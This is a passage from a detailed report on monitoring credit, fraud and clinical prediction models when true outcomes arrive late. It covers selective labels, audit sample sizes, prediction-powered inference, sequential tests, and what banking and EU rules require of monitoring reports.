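The label scenario is also an odd model of evasion. In the last window, relabelling cut the fraud rate from 3.4% to 0.2% and F1 from 0.142 to 0.008, both drops of about 94%. F1 would fall by roughly that much if the model flagged as many payments as before and still caught the same share of the remaining frauds, because almost all of its warnings would then be false. Solozobov describes the scenario as fraudsters evading the model, but the figures fit a shop where fraud has nearly stopped. The actual F1 of 0.008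 is therefore a poor guide to how much damage successful evasion would do.

### What the bank would have seen

A bank has no undisturbed copy of its own month to compare with. Without the copy, it sees only one series of scores, and these fall in every scenario because the labels are getting older:

| Window | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy score, undisturbed | 0.751 | 0.607 | 0.573 | 0.456 | 0.294 |
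| Proxy score, noise in the inputs | 0.653 | 0.497 | 0.439 | 0.306 | 0.105 |
| Actual score, undisturbed | 0.524 | 0.408 | 0.355 | 0.256 | 0.167 |

If detection required a change to the status the committee would otherwise have seen, noise would count as detected in two of five windows, and noise with flipped labels in one.

An engineer looking at the features would have noticed the noise easily. The feature PSI was between 12.9 and 15.1 under noise, against an alarm threshold of 0.25, and stayed below that threshold in the undisturbed run. So the test is good evidence that the toolkit can detect grossly corrupted inputs in otherwise steady data. It provides little evidence about smaller changes, since even the weakest noise pushed the feature reading to zero. The sufficiency score responded weakly, falling by only 0.098 in the first window while the feature reading fell from 0.952 to 0.

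In the undisturbed run, the proxy status was "degraded" in windows 2 and 3, when the actual status was already "insufficient". The proxy status reached "insufficient" only in window 4, about two months late. Solozobov writes in the method description that the actual score falls below 0.5 in windows 4 and 5, but the results table shows it below 0.5 from window 2.

Solozobov argues that the proxy score's eventual fall in the undisturbed run is a correct signal, not a false alarm, because evidence gets weaker as labels age. That is reasonable, but the bank knows how old its labels are without any indicators. If proxy reliability and representativeness had stayed at their window 1 values, the score would still have been about 0.47 in window 4. By window 5, even a perfect model with unchanged inputs could not have scored above 0.40.

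Completeness and freshness carry half of the weight in S and are identical in the proxy and actual versions, so the two scores would tend to fall together even if the indicators were worthless. Solozobov acknowledges this and recommends that future work report the errors in the other two parts separately. Representativeness is not a fully independent test either, because the actual version also measures a difference between distributions, and Solozobov calls that comparison partly tautological.

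That leaves reliability. In the undisturbed run, where nobody had tampered with the data, the proxy and actual values were:

| Window | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reliability | 0.766 | 0.663 | 0.734 | 0.733 | 0.641 |
| Actual reliability (F1) | 0.178 | 0.182 | 0.152 | 0.165 | 0.142 |

The proxy and F1 are on different scales, so their levels are not comparable, but a useful proxy should still rise and fall with F1. The proxy moved in the same direction as F1 in only one of four steps, between windows 4 and 5. Five windows are too few to prove that the proxy is useless, and the changes in F1 were small, but this is the most realistic comparison in the study and it does not support the proxy.

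### Eleven years of loans

The credit test used 1,370,742 loans made between 2008 and 2018 by Lending Club, a US online lender. The test trained a simple model on the 2008 loans, and the software then monitored the model for ten years without retraining. This test used a composite alert instead of the sufficiency score. The composite adds up the weights of whichever of four monitors raise an alarm: 1/6 for the score PSI, 1/3 for the feature PSI, and 1/4 each for average entropy and for a KS statistic on the model's confidence.

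These are some of the results with nothing injected:

| Year | Default rate | Score PSI | Feature PSI | Entropy | Confidence KS | Composite | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm threshold | | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.15 | | |
| 2009 | 13% | 0.014 | 0.506 | 0.611 | 0.069 | 0.583 | low |
| 2010 | 13% | 0.052 | 1.001 | 0.618 | 0.090 | 0.583 | low |
| 2011 | 15% | 0.243 | 1.402 | 0.641 | 0.152 | 0.833 | critical |
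| 2013 | 16% | 1.029 | 1.890 | 0.765 | 0.406 | 1.000 | critical |
| 2018 | 25% | 0.759 | 1.958 | 0.707 | 0.303 | 1.000 | critical |

The severity rose from low to critical in 2011 and stayed critical for the remaining seven years. The confidence KS triggered the change when it passed its threshold by 0.002. In these data, the composite skipped every level between the lowest and the highest, although the study presents it as a graduated scale that lets a bank escalate step by step.

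The entropy monitor raised an alarm every year. Its threshold of 0.5 seems too low for this business. A model that gave every borrower a 13% risk, the correct average in 2009, would have an entropy of about 0.56 bits, so it would set off the alarm on the first day even with perfect calibration.

The critical rating may still have been right. The financial crisis, the lender's growth and a default rate that reached 27% in 2017 are good reasons to distrust a model from 2008, and the study describes the setup as a stress test rather than normal practice. But the results don't include the model's error rate in any year, so they don't show when the model started to fail, or whether 2011 was too early or too late for a critical rating. A committee that received the same rating eight years in a row would also learn nothing new from it after the first year.

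The study next added noise to applicants' income, debt ratio and use of revolving credit, which at least doubled the usual spread of these features from 2013 on. But the composite differed from the undisturbed run in only one of the ten years, 2011, when severity was already critical. In most years, all four monitors were raising alarms even without the noise.

The study therefore uses the raw readings instead, and reports that these distinguish injected damage from natural change. In some years the difference was large, up to 1.84 for the feature PSI. In 2013, however, noise raised the feature PSI only from 1.890 to 1.944, still below the undisturbed value for 2018. An analyst who saw only the 1.944 would have had no reason to suspect a new fault. The study acknowledges that operators don't have undisturbed figures for comparison and would have to rely on levels and trends.

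Two of the four readings moved the wrong way in 2013. Noise lowered the average entropy from 0.765 to 0.736 and the confidence KS from 0.406 to 0.380, so the model looked healthier on both measures when its inputs were corrupted. One likely reason is that noise makes inputs more extreme, like the feed in the earlier example that tripled everyone's income.

When the study flipped up to 25% of the default labels and left the features alone, no reading changed by even a thousandth. The study describes this as a check that the software works as the theory requires, which is fairer than calling it a detection rate of 0%. It also stresses that the boundary between detectable and undetectable changes was the same for loans as for fraud, but that would be true of any dataset when the monitors never use labels.

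The noise scenarios add noise to a feature but keep the old labels. According to the study, this changes both the recorded inputs and how outcomes depend on them. For example, if recorded income is partly random, it predicts default less well than real income did. The scenarios are closer to a faulty data feed than to a new kind of applicant, so success on them is weak evidence that the software would recognise a harmful change in who applies.

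### Settings and replies

Solozobov acknowledges that the weights are heuristic and that other weights would give different error rates. The scores also depend heavily on the reliability threshold. The toolkit's standard threshold for fraud models is 0.7, but Solozobov lowered it to 0.15 because the simple model's F1 was only about 0.13. At 0.7, the actual score in the first undisturbed window would have been about 0.13 instead of 0.524. Even with complete, brand-new labels and unchanged inputs, the model's F1 of 0.133 would have given a score of only 0.66, so no window could have earned the status "sufficient".

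The formula would also need changes before a card lender could use it. With an 18-month default window, almost none of the accounts opened in the past year have a final label. Completeness would therefore be close to zero every month for any model, and so would the gate and the whole score. The lender could measure completeness on older accounts instead, but it would have to explain how that figure relates to recent decisions.

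Solozobov also simulated how the score falls over 180 days without new labels. After 60 days it was 0.418 with no drift, 0.346 with a change in the inputs, and 0.242 with a change in the outcomes. This order reflects the simulator's assumptions rather than observed data, because a decay function for each kind of drift is built in. It is still the order one would fear, since the most harmful change is also the hardest to see. The suggestion that banks should verify some outcomes at least every 30 days, which Solozobov calls provisional, likewise depends on the assumed rate at which freshness falls.

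The study lists further limits. It used one dataset with artificial drift, tested three of the seven kinds of indicator, and had no scenario in which only the share of frauds changed. It did not test whether acting on a low score would have been the right decision. It also did not compare the composite with single indicators, so it does not show whether combining them helps.

The main reply to such criticism is that the score is a governance tool, not a new way to detect drift. Solozobov argues that hundreds of detection methods already exist, but committees lack a way to relate them to the quality of their evidence. Separating evidence into completeness, freshness, reliability and representativeness seems useful. A committee can understand and check, for example, that 60% of recent decisions have no outcome yet and that its newest labels are five months old. The case for combining such figures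 with estimates from indicators through multiplication and addition is weaker, because the result doesn't show which part is known and which is a guess.

The paper and the project page name the failures that each indicator misses, so the framework can be defended as more explicit about its blind spot than an ordinary dashboard, which appears complete. But the score in the last window was 0.294 whether the labels were intact or almost every fraud had been relabelled, so a committee member who sees only the score has no warning of the relabelling.

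Solozobov suggests that the detection rates may be good enough for payments, because attacks typically alter the features as well as the pattern of fraud, but also warns that fraudsters deliberately match the profile of legitimate customers. Both happen, so a bank would need to know how common each is among its own fraud cases before relying on the 100% figure. It would also need to know how much attacks usually change the features, since few are likely to push a feature's PSI to 13.

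### Evidence for other monitoring tools

These weaknesses are easy to find because Solozobov published the figures for each window and the code. Most monitoring tools offer less to examine. This is the full breakdown of the 78 sources in Naveed and colleagues' review that present an approach or a tool:

| Evaluation | Sources |
|---|---|
| None, only claims about use in production | 45 |
| Offline or controlled | 24 |
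| Live production | 9 |

Of the 45 sources without an evaluation, 42 are grey literature, mostly tool websites. One supplier claims more than 4,000 teams as users, and another says it monitors over 10 billion model outputs. Such figures are evidence that people buy a product and that it can handle a heavy load, but not that its alarms are correct.

Some of the live evaluations also give no evidence of better decisions. Across the review, evaluations mostly measured technical detection, model performance and speed, and rarely measured effects on staff or business results. Naveed and colleagues also separate direct evidence, such as a detection rate, from indirect evidence, such as a model that improves after an alarm leads to retraining. The retraining alone might have caused the improvement, whatever prompted it.

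Only two of the review's 94 sources monitored concept shift, which it calls concept drift. The review classes both among evaluations on datasets, so none of its nine live evaluations covered concept shift, the kind of failure that matters most during a blind period. By contrast, Solozobov counts more than 500 papers on drift detection. The gap arises partly because the reviewers excluded methods that had been tested only on benchmarks and that no practitioner had developed or used. A test like either of Solozobov's would not by itself qualify a method for inclusion.

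The counts have other limits. The reviewers read only English sources, looked at only the first 200 results of their Google search, and did not grade the quality of what they included. A different search would have produced somewhat different counts, but only a very different one could have shown live evaluation to be common.

Naveed and colleagues recommend comparing proxies with labels once the labels arrive, both for cases that raised an alarm and for cases that did not. Before buying a tool, the card lender can make this comparison by running the tool on its fully labelled older cards as if the labels were still missing, then counting how many real declines the tool caught and how many of its alarms were false. A supplier's detection rate on artificial noise cannot replace that count.

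## Outcomes missing for a reason, and labelled audits

Even the lender's fully labelled older cards are incomplete evidence, because they all belong to people the lender accepted. Waiting longer will not show whether the applicants it declined would have repaid. Missing labels do little harm when they are missing at random, but here the model influenced which ones are missing.

### When the decision affects the label

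Selective labels are outcomes that people can observe only after one of the possible decisions. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) credits the term to a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues, which used bail as its main example. A judge who keeps a defendant in jail cannot learn whether that person would have come back for trial. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists cases in laboratory testing, child welfare, hiring and financial auditing. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* also reports research on lending, which found that tests on approved applicants systematically misrepresent a model's accuracy and fairness for all applicants.

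Suppose a lender accepts 1,000 of 1,500 applicants, and 50 of those accepted default. The default rate is 5% among accepted applicants, but among all applicants it could be anywhere from 3.3%, if none of the other 500 would have defaulted, to 36.7%, if all of them would have. To narrow that range, the lender has to make an assumption about the applicants it declined, usually that they carry the same risk as accepted applicants with the same file. This assumption fails if underwriters acted on information they didn't record. In such cases, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives only a range of possible values for a model's performance.

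Fraud investigators create a similar gap when they mainly check the payments a model marks. In the earlier example, a bank's model marked 2,000 of 100,000 payments and caught 80 of the 100 frauds. If the bank recorded only the frauds its investigators confirmed among the marked payments, the model's measured recall would be 100% every month, however many frauds it missed. Cardholders' reports fill this gap only for the frauds that cardholders notice.

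In hospitals, a correct warning can prevent the event it predicted. Take 1,000 patients, of whom a model marks 100 as likely to deteriorate. Without treatment, 60 of those 100 would deteriorate, but doctors act on the warnings and prevent 40 of the 60 cases:

| | If nobody acted | What the hospital records |
|---|---|---|
| Marked patients who deteriorate | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 20 of 900 | 20 of 900 |
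| Precision | 60% | 20% |
| Recall | 75% | 50% |

The model looks worse as the doctors get better at using the warnings. If the hospital retrains the model on these records, the new version will underestimate how dangerous the warning signs are.

The opposite can happen too. If doctors give less treatment to patients whom a model expects to die, more of those patients die and the model looks accurate. Van Amsterdam and colleagues described this problem in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025). According to *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025), van Amsterdam and colleagues also argue that an effective model should change the world, so some change in the data is a sign of success.

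Predictions that alter outcomes are generally called performative predictions, a term from a 2020 paper by Perdomo and colleagues. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) combines this problem with that of selective labels. Each model the lender introduces can change how applicants behave and also determines whose repayment the lender will see.

### How many cases to audit

A labelled audit avoids the gap by choosing cases at random and then establishing their true outcomes. The sample must include cases that the model cleared, because every missed disease or fraud is among them. Audits would be needed even without this gap, because concept shift can leave every proxy unchanged.

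Consider a hospital whose model reads chest X-rays. Each audit takes a random sample of recent images, and radiologists read them without seeing the model's answers. The usual 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(error rate × (1 − error rate) ÷ number of cases)

If the model is wrong 10% of the time, 400 images give a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. A margin of 1 point takes about 3,460 images, nearly nine times as many, because the margin shrinks only with the square root of the sample size.

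Detecting a change takes more cases than these margins suggest. Suppose the error rate rises from 10% to 13%. With 400 images, the chance that the audit finds a statistically significant rise is only about one half. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the standard formula for the number required. For an 80% chance of detection at the 5% significance level, it is:

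number of cases = 0.1 × 0.9 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.03² ≈ 785

The true error rate can be above zero even when an audit finds no errors. If the rate were 1%, the chance of finding no errors in 300 cases would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. An audit of 300 cases with no errors therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, error rates above about 1%. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases, so showing that errors occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases takes about 3,000 cases without an error.

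### Small groups and rare events

If 5% of the hospital's images come from a clinic with an old scanner, a random sample of 400 will contain about 20 from that clinic, and the margin of error for the clinic will be about 13 points. A simple random sample would need about 8,000 images to include 400 from the clinic. A stratified sample sets the number for each group in advance, so the hospital can take 400 images from the clinic and 400 from everywhere else.

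The hospital must then weight the results. If the error rate is 30% at the clinic and 9% elsewhere, the raw error rate across the 800 images is 19.5%, but the true overall rate is 0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 9%, or about 10%.

Rare events are harder to audit. In the bank's example, one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, so an audit of 400 random payments has a 67% chance of containing no fraud. Recall is then zero divided by zero, which some monitoring software reports as 0% or 100%, causing sudden jumps on the dashboard. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* recommends reporting no value instead.

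To measure recall, the bank has to look for missed frauds among the 98,000 payments the model cleared. There are normally 20, rising to 60 after fraudsters learn to imitate ordinary customers. If the bank phones 15,000 of the cardholders, it will find about three missed frauds in a normal month and about nine after the change. An alarm set at seven or more missed frauds would catch the change 81% of the time and go off falsely in about 4% of months, but few banks would phone 15,000 customers a month to check one model.

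Stratifying by score can reduce the number of calls needed. If 15 of the 20 missed frauds are among the 5,000 payments with scores just below the threshold, 1,000 calls to that group would also find about three in a normal month, and about nine if missed frauds tripled there. However, the new frauds may look ordinary enough to score very low, and the calls would then still find about three. The bank should therefore sample suspicious payments more heavily but give every payment some known chance of selection.

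Han and colleagues study audits that set a separate threshold for each outcome, as in the earlier example of a tool that must list sepsis for 90% of the patients who have it. With two outcomes and 95% confidence, their method needs at least 42 patients with sepsis. With fewer, it can guarantee the 90% rate only by listing sepsis for everyone. If 2% of patients have sepsis, the hospital would have to review about 2,100 random records to find 42. Han and colleagues also show that the number of labels needed per outcome grows with the number of outcomes, because all the thresholds have to be right at once.

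### What it costs to establish the truth

If a radiologist needs five minutes for each image, an audit of 785 images takes about 65 hours. Pham and colleagues name other obstacles, including data that change faster than people can label them and privacy rules that keep reviewers away from the data.

Reviewers also make mistakes. If they misjudge 5% of images, independently of the model, a true error rate of 10% will look like 14%, because most of their mistakes fall on images the model classified correctly. A second reviewer can reduce random mistakes but not a bias that both reviewers share. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* notes that ordinary records alone cannot show whether a difference between groups is real or comes from biased labels. Finding out may take a specially designed experiment.

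Declined applicants have no outcomes to review, so the lender would have to lend to some of them to see who defaults. It might approve one in 50 at random, then count each of those borrowers as 50 declined applicants when it estimates the model's errors. With 400 such borrowers and a default rate of 20%, the margin of error on that rate would be about 4 percentage points. With a $500 limit on each card, the 80 defaults would cost up to $40,000.

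Random approvals raise an ethical problem because the lender expects many of these people to default, and a default damages a person's credit record for years. But 320 of the 400 would get credit they could repay and would otherwise not have had. The argument for random approvals is strongest just below the threshold, where the lender is almost willing to lend anyway, though outcomes there are weak evidence about applicants with much worse scores. Low credit limits reduce the harm, but they may also prevent some of the defaults the lender is trying to count.

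Lenders that use several underwriters may already have outcomes for some applicants whom one underwriter would have refused. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the fact that a person refused by one decision-maker might have been accepted by another. For example, a strict underwriter might approve 60 of every 100 borderline applicants, of whom 1.8 default on average, while a lenient one approves 80, of whom 4.8 default. If both see the same mix of applicants, and the lenient one accepts everyone the strict one would, the extra 20 people account for three defaults, a rate of 15%. This estimate doesn't require an experiment, but the outcomes for the 20 applicants whom both would refuse remain unknown.

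Simple reweighting of accepted applicants cannot fill that last gap. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections for biased samples often fail on selective labels, even when the data record everything the decision-makers knew. If a lender applies a fixed cut-off, for example, there are no accepted applicants below it to reweight. They propose using cases where experts consistently agree. If every underwriter refuses a certain kind of file, the lender could treat those applicants as defaulters. This is reasonable when the experts are right, but any prejudice they share will enter the training data.

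No audit can establish some outcomes. A hospital cannot observe what would have happened to a treated patient without the treatment. It could hide the warnings for a random half of marked patients and compare the two halves, but few doctors would agree to that once they believed the warnings saved lives. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, notes that high stakes make careful evaluation both essential and harder. Nor can any expert find out before the window closes in June 2028 who will have defaulted on cards opened in December 2026.

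### Prediction-powered inference

Where true labels are available but expensive, the auditor can combine a few of them with many cheap guesses. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this method, which Zhang and colleagues use to correct an error rate based on guesses. Its margin is:

margin = 1.96 × √(variance of (truth − guess) ÷ labelled cases + variance of guesses ÷ unlabelled cases)

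With many unlabelled cases, the second term almost disappears, and the margin depends mostly on how far the guesses stray from the truth.

Suppose a bank's chatbot gives a wrong answer 10% of the time. Experts check 400 random answers, and a language model judges those and another 20,000. The table compares a good judge with a poor one:

| | Good judge | Poor judge |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that it catches | 80% | 50% |
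| Right answers that it marks as wrong | 3% | 20% |
| Error rate if the bank simply trusts it | 10.7% | 23% |
| Margin with the 400 expert labels alone | 2.9 points | 2.9 points |
| Margin with the original method | 2.2 points | 4.6 points |
| Margin with PPI++ | 2.0 points | 2.9 points |

The corrected estimate is right on average with either judge. But a poor judge adds noise, which makes the original method's margin of error wider than the one from the expert labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by giving the judge's guesses an adjustable weight, which falls towards zero when they are uninformative.

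Chen and colleagues turn this into a planning rule. The number of true labels required falls by a proportion of roughly R², the squared correlation between guesses and truth, if unlabelled cases far outnumber labelled ones. For the good judge, R² is about 0.56, so a margin of 1 point requires about 1,530 expert labels instead of 3,460. For the poor judge, R² is about 0.05, so the number required falls by only about 5%.

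Credit scores would also save the lender little. If half of its borrowers have a 1% risk of default and half have a 9% risk, perfectly calibrated scores would have an R² of only about 0.03. The scores may be useful for setting limits, but they are poor predictors of which borrowers will default.

The labelled cases must still be a random sample. This rules out using cases that investigators chose because they looked suspicious, or using only accepted applicants when the question is about everyone who applied.

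### Checking after every case

An ordinary significance test is designed for one look at the data. If a hospital runs a separate 5% test on a healthy model every month for two years, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 71%. Sequential tests let people check as often as they like.

The idea is to bet against the model. Suppose the hospital tolerates an error rate of 10%. It starts with an imaginary $1 and, after each audited case, multiplies its money by:

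1 + stake × (result − 0.10)

The result is 1 if the model was wrong and 0 if it was right. With a stake of 10/9, an error doubles the money and a correct answer reduces it by one-ninth. If the error rate is 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1, so the game is fair. At a lower error rate, the hospital loses on average.

Ville's inequality, named after the mathematician Jean Ville, who published it in 1939, limits how lucky a gambler can be in such a game:

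P(the money ever reaches c times the starting amount) ≤ 1 ÷ c

If a gambler could reach $20 with a probability above 5%, stopping there would leave them with more than $1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game. The hospital can therefore raise an alarm at $20 with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, even if it checks after every image for years.

If the true error rate is 20%, the money grows by about 4.5% per case and typically reaches $20 after about 67 cases. If the rate is 15%, reaching $20 takes about 780 cases with the same stake, but only about 245 with half that stake. A poorly chosen stake can therefore delay the alarm considerably, but it does not weaken the guarantee.

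Timans and colleagues use this kind of bet and adjust the stake to recent results. Their test needs the true label of every monitored case, which must arrive after the decision and before the next bet. It doesn't need a labelled reference set or any assumption about what kind of shift may occur. The user only has to state the highest acceptable error rate.

They tested it on 16 years of satellite images, with a model trained on the first 11, and on gradual wear in a ship's gas turbine. A simple running average of the errors raised too many false alarms. Their method was the fastest of those that kept the guarantee.

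A long healthy period can slow detection, because the bets lose money during it. With the fixed stake above, 100 cases at an error rate of 10% would typically reduce $1 to less than 3 cents, and a later rise to 20% would then take about 150 cases to detect instead of 67. The adaptive stake reduces this problem by dropping to zero when recent errors are at or below the limit.

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) tests whether outcomes still relate to features as they used to. Its method, a version of the conformal test martingales described earlier, compares the size of each new error with the errors on a labelled reference set from before deployment. It also needs the true label of every monitored case.

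WATCH also runs a second test on the features alone, which needs no labels. When that test finds a change, WATCH starts reweighting the reference cases to resemble the new ones, so a mild covariate shift should not cause an alarm. If the main test still raises one, the new population is probably too different to adjust for. If only the main test raises an alarm, the likely cause is concept shift.

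On medical spending data, WATCH detected a harmful concept shift after 116 cases on average, compared with 537 for an older betting test that tracked the error rate directly. It was at least three times as fast on two other datasets. Both tests allowed a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. But an alarm from WATCH doesn't necessarily mean the model has got worse, because unusually small errors can also trigger one. A committee that has set a limit on errors should prefer the test by Timans and colleagues, while an engineer looking for a cause would learn more from WATCH.

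The WATCH guarantee also holds only if new cases do not depend on the order of earlier ones. The first four versions of the paper left out this condition, and the researchers corrected the theorem after using an AI model, Claude Opus 5, to review it.

A team that cannot label every case can run either test on a random sample, treating the sampled cases as the stream. Zhang and colleagues instead add guesses for the unlabelled cases. In their language-model test, the alarm came about 19 steps earlier when the weakest judge's guesses had an adjustable weight, as in PPI++, than when they had full weight. However, their experiments allowed a false-alarm probability of up to 25% by default.

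A sequential test remains valid when labels arrive late, as long as the delay is unrelated to the outcome. According to *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026), the software can then place its bets in the order in which labels arrive, and delay only slows detection. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) similarly requires that cases for audit be chosen uniformly and independently of labels nobody has seen yet.

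Credit labels violate the condition about lateness, because defaults arrive before good outcomes. The first five labels from a new group of cards would all be defaults. If the lender counted each default as an error and bet in order of arrival, those five bets would turn $1 into $32 and set off the alarm for any model. The lender should wait until every card in the group reaches the same age, then enter all the results in random order.

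### How often to audit

An organisation should set the interval between audits according to how long it is willing to leave a failure undetected. Suppose the hospital's model reads 200 images a day and its error rate rises from 10% to 13%, which adds six errors a day. If the hospital will accept at most 360 extra errors before someone acts, it has 60 days to detect the rise and act on it.

In the worst case, the failure starts just after an audit has drawn its sample. The hospital then has to wait for the next audit, for the radiologists' readings, and for a decision. An audit may also miss the failure, so the hospital may need several:

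longest undetected failure = number of audits needed × interval + label delay + decision time

With 785 images, each audit has an 80% chance of detecting the rise. Two audits in a row both miss it 4% of the time, so two are enough for 95% confidence. If the readings take 10 days and the decision takes five, the interval between audits can be at most (60 − 15) ÷ 2, or 22.5 days. Each sample should come from the last few days, because older images would dilute a recent failure.

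A single larger audit, of about 1,300 images, has a 95% chance of detecting the rise, so the audits can be 45 days apart. This needs about 10,500 readings a year, compared with 12,700 for the smaller audits, but the average failure would last about eight days longer before someone acted on it.

Label delay can keep a performance alarm from going off during the monitoring period. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated an alarm that goes off when precision falls by more than 5% from its starting level. With immediate labels, the alarm went off soon after the decline began, and with labels a week late it went off several steps later. With labels a month or a year late, it never went off within the simulated period. The paper describes a year's delay as arguably the most realistic for mental-health outcomes.

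The lender has the same problem. If its committee will tolerate a failure for at most 12 months, no schedule of audits based on 18-month labels can meet that limit. The lender could instead use default within six months as the label, which leaves up to six months for detecting the failure and deciding what to do. Audits based on this label would miss a change that affects only later defaults.

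## Telling governance users what the monitoring cannot see

An audit schedule protects a lender only if its committee knows which decisions the audits have covered. The monitoring team could run careful audits and still report every indicator as green, without mentioning that nobody has compared the past 18 months of decisions with final outcomes. Laws and supervisory guidance leave the team considerable freedom over what it tells the committee.

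### What the rules require

For 15 years the main US text on bank models was SR 11-7, a letter that the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued in 2011. If a model predicted events far ahead, the bank was to track "early warning" measures soon after introducing it. These measures were meant to supplement later tests against outcomes, not replace them.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued jointly with the OCC and the FDIC on 17 April 2026, replaced that letter. The new text, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, has no such passage. Banks should still compare a model's outputs with real outcomes, but how they do so depends partly on "data availability". The agencies mention neither delayed outcomes nor proxy indicators. They expect monitoring to account for changes in clients, products and markets, and they accept comparison with other models as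 one way to assess a model's design.

The agencies' most useful advice for a blind period is meant for banks that urgently need a model before validation is complete. They advise such a bank to pay more attention to the model's limitations, tell the relevant people about them, and choose controls such as limits on use or closer monitoring. A lender in December 2026 is in a similar position because it once validated its model but has not yet validated the model's recent decisions. The agencies don't draw this parallel, but a lender could reasonably follow the same advice.

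The guidance is not enforceable, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. It covers ordinary credit and fraud models but excludes generative and agentic AI. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the agencies also withdrew the OCC's 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models.

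Solozobov still treats SR 11-7 as current and argues that neither it nor the EU's AI Act specifies how to monitor a model without labels. That claim is slightly overstated for SR 11-7 but true of the text that replaced it.

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, to monitor the system after release. According to a summary by the vendor Standard Intelligence, the provider must systematically collect, document and analyse relevant data throughout the system's lifetime. The data must allow the provider to judge whether the system still meets the Act's requirements, including accuracy. A drift report could count as relevant data, but it cannot establish accuracy, and the Act contains no instructions for outcomes that arrive late.

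The monitoring duty in Article 72 seems to be formally in force already, because the Act's general start date was 2 August 2026 and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) did not postpone that article. The regulation did postpone the rules that define high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as credit scoring and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products such as medical devices. No credit model is legally high-risk until December 2027, so the duty does not apply to any of them before then. Models that only detect financial fraud are outside the credit-scoring category.

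According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a type of system already on the market before the relevant date also stays exempt as long as its design does not change. Public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private lender that introduces a credit model in 2026 and never alters it may therefore remain exempt from Article 72 for as long as it uses the model, even though a model that nobody updates is especially exposed to concept shift.

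The European Union replaced the Commission's planned binding template for monitoring plans with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. The guidance would be a natural place to specify what a provider should report while outcome data are missing.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires medical device manufacturers to report a death or serious injury that a device may have caused, normally within 30 days of learning of it. These reports cover harm that someone has noticed and connected with the device, which may never happen with a missed diagnosis. In their 2021 principles for machine learning, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts ask developers to monitor deployed models' performance but do not explain how to do so without labels. In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including how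 to detect drift, so it had apparently not settled on a method by then.

In March 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards, published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). The report surveys problems and sets no requirements. It draws on 87 papers and on three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It sorts monitoring into six categories: whether the system works as intended, whether its infrastructure is reliable, how people interact with it, whether it is secure, whether it complies with the law, and what its large-scale effects are.

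Rao and colleagues define monitoring as any type of measurement, so tracking a proxy counts, but they don't say that it is enough. They describe best practices and validated methods as still at an early stage. Their open questions include how often to monitor and how to balance automated and human checks. They wrote mainly with generative AI in mind, which the new bank guidance does not cover.

A bank can therefore comply with all of these texts and still tell its committee very little about what the monitoring would miss.

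### What a report should state

Engineers in other industries have a form for this. A safety case, or more generally an assurance case, sets out a claim about a system, the evidence for it, and the argument that connects them. Britain began to require safety cases from offshore oil and gas operators after the fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The advantage for readers is that they can find the weakest step and question it. A monitoring report can do the same on one page if it states:

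1. the claim, such as "the inputs have not changed" or "the error rate is below 10%"
2. the signals behind the claim, with the smallest change they could have detected
3. the assumptions that connect the signals to the claim
4. the failures that would not have shown
5. the date of the last labelled check and the decisions it covered
6. the compensating control for those failures, and the person who owns it
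7. the date or event on which the conclusion expires

The labelled check needs two dates, one for when it was finished and one for when the newest cards it covers were opened, because a check finished in December 2026 covers no cards opened after June 2025. A dashboard that reads "last validated December 2026" would be accurate, but most readers would assume the check covered this year's decisions.

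A compensating control has to find or limit the failures that the signals miss. Running the drift tests daily instead of monthly would not compensate for missed concept shift, because the daily tests cannot detect it either. A lower credit limit also detects nothing, but it would count as a compensating control because it limits the loss from each default. In the earlier example of rising rents, defaults among borrowers whom the model had not marked rose from 20 to 40 for each month's cards. The 20 extra defaults could cost up to $60,000 with a credit limit of $3,000, but up to $20,000 with a limit of $1,000.

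The owner should have the authority to restrict the model. If the owner is the engineer who runs the dashboard, there may be nobody who can act on it.

The control can determine the conclusion's expiry date. Suppose the committee is willing to risk $60,000 in extra losses based on one report. If each month's cards could add $20,000 in losses, the committee can rely on the conclusion for three months, or for one month if they could add $60,000.

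### Which failures each signal misses

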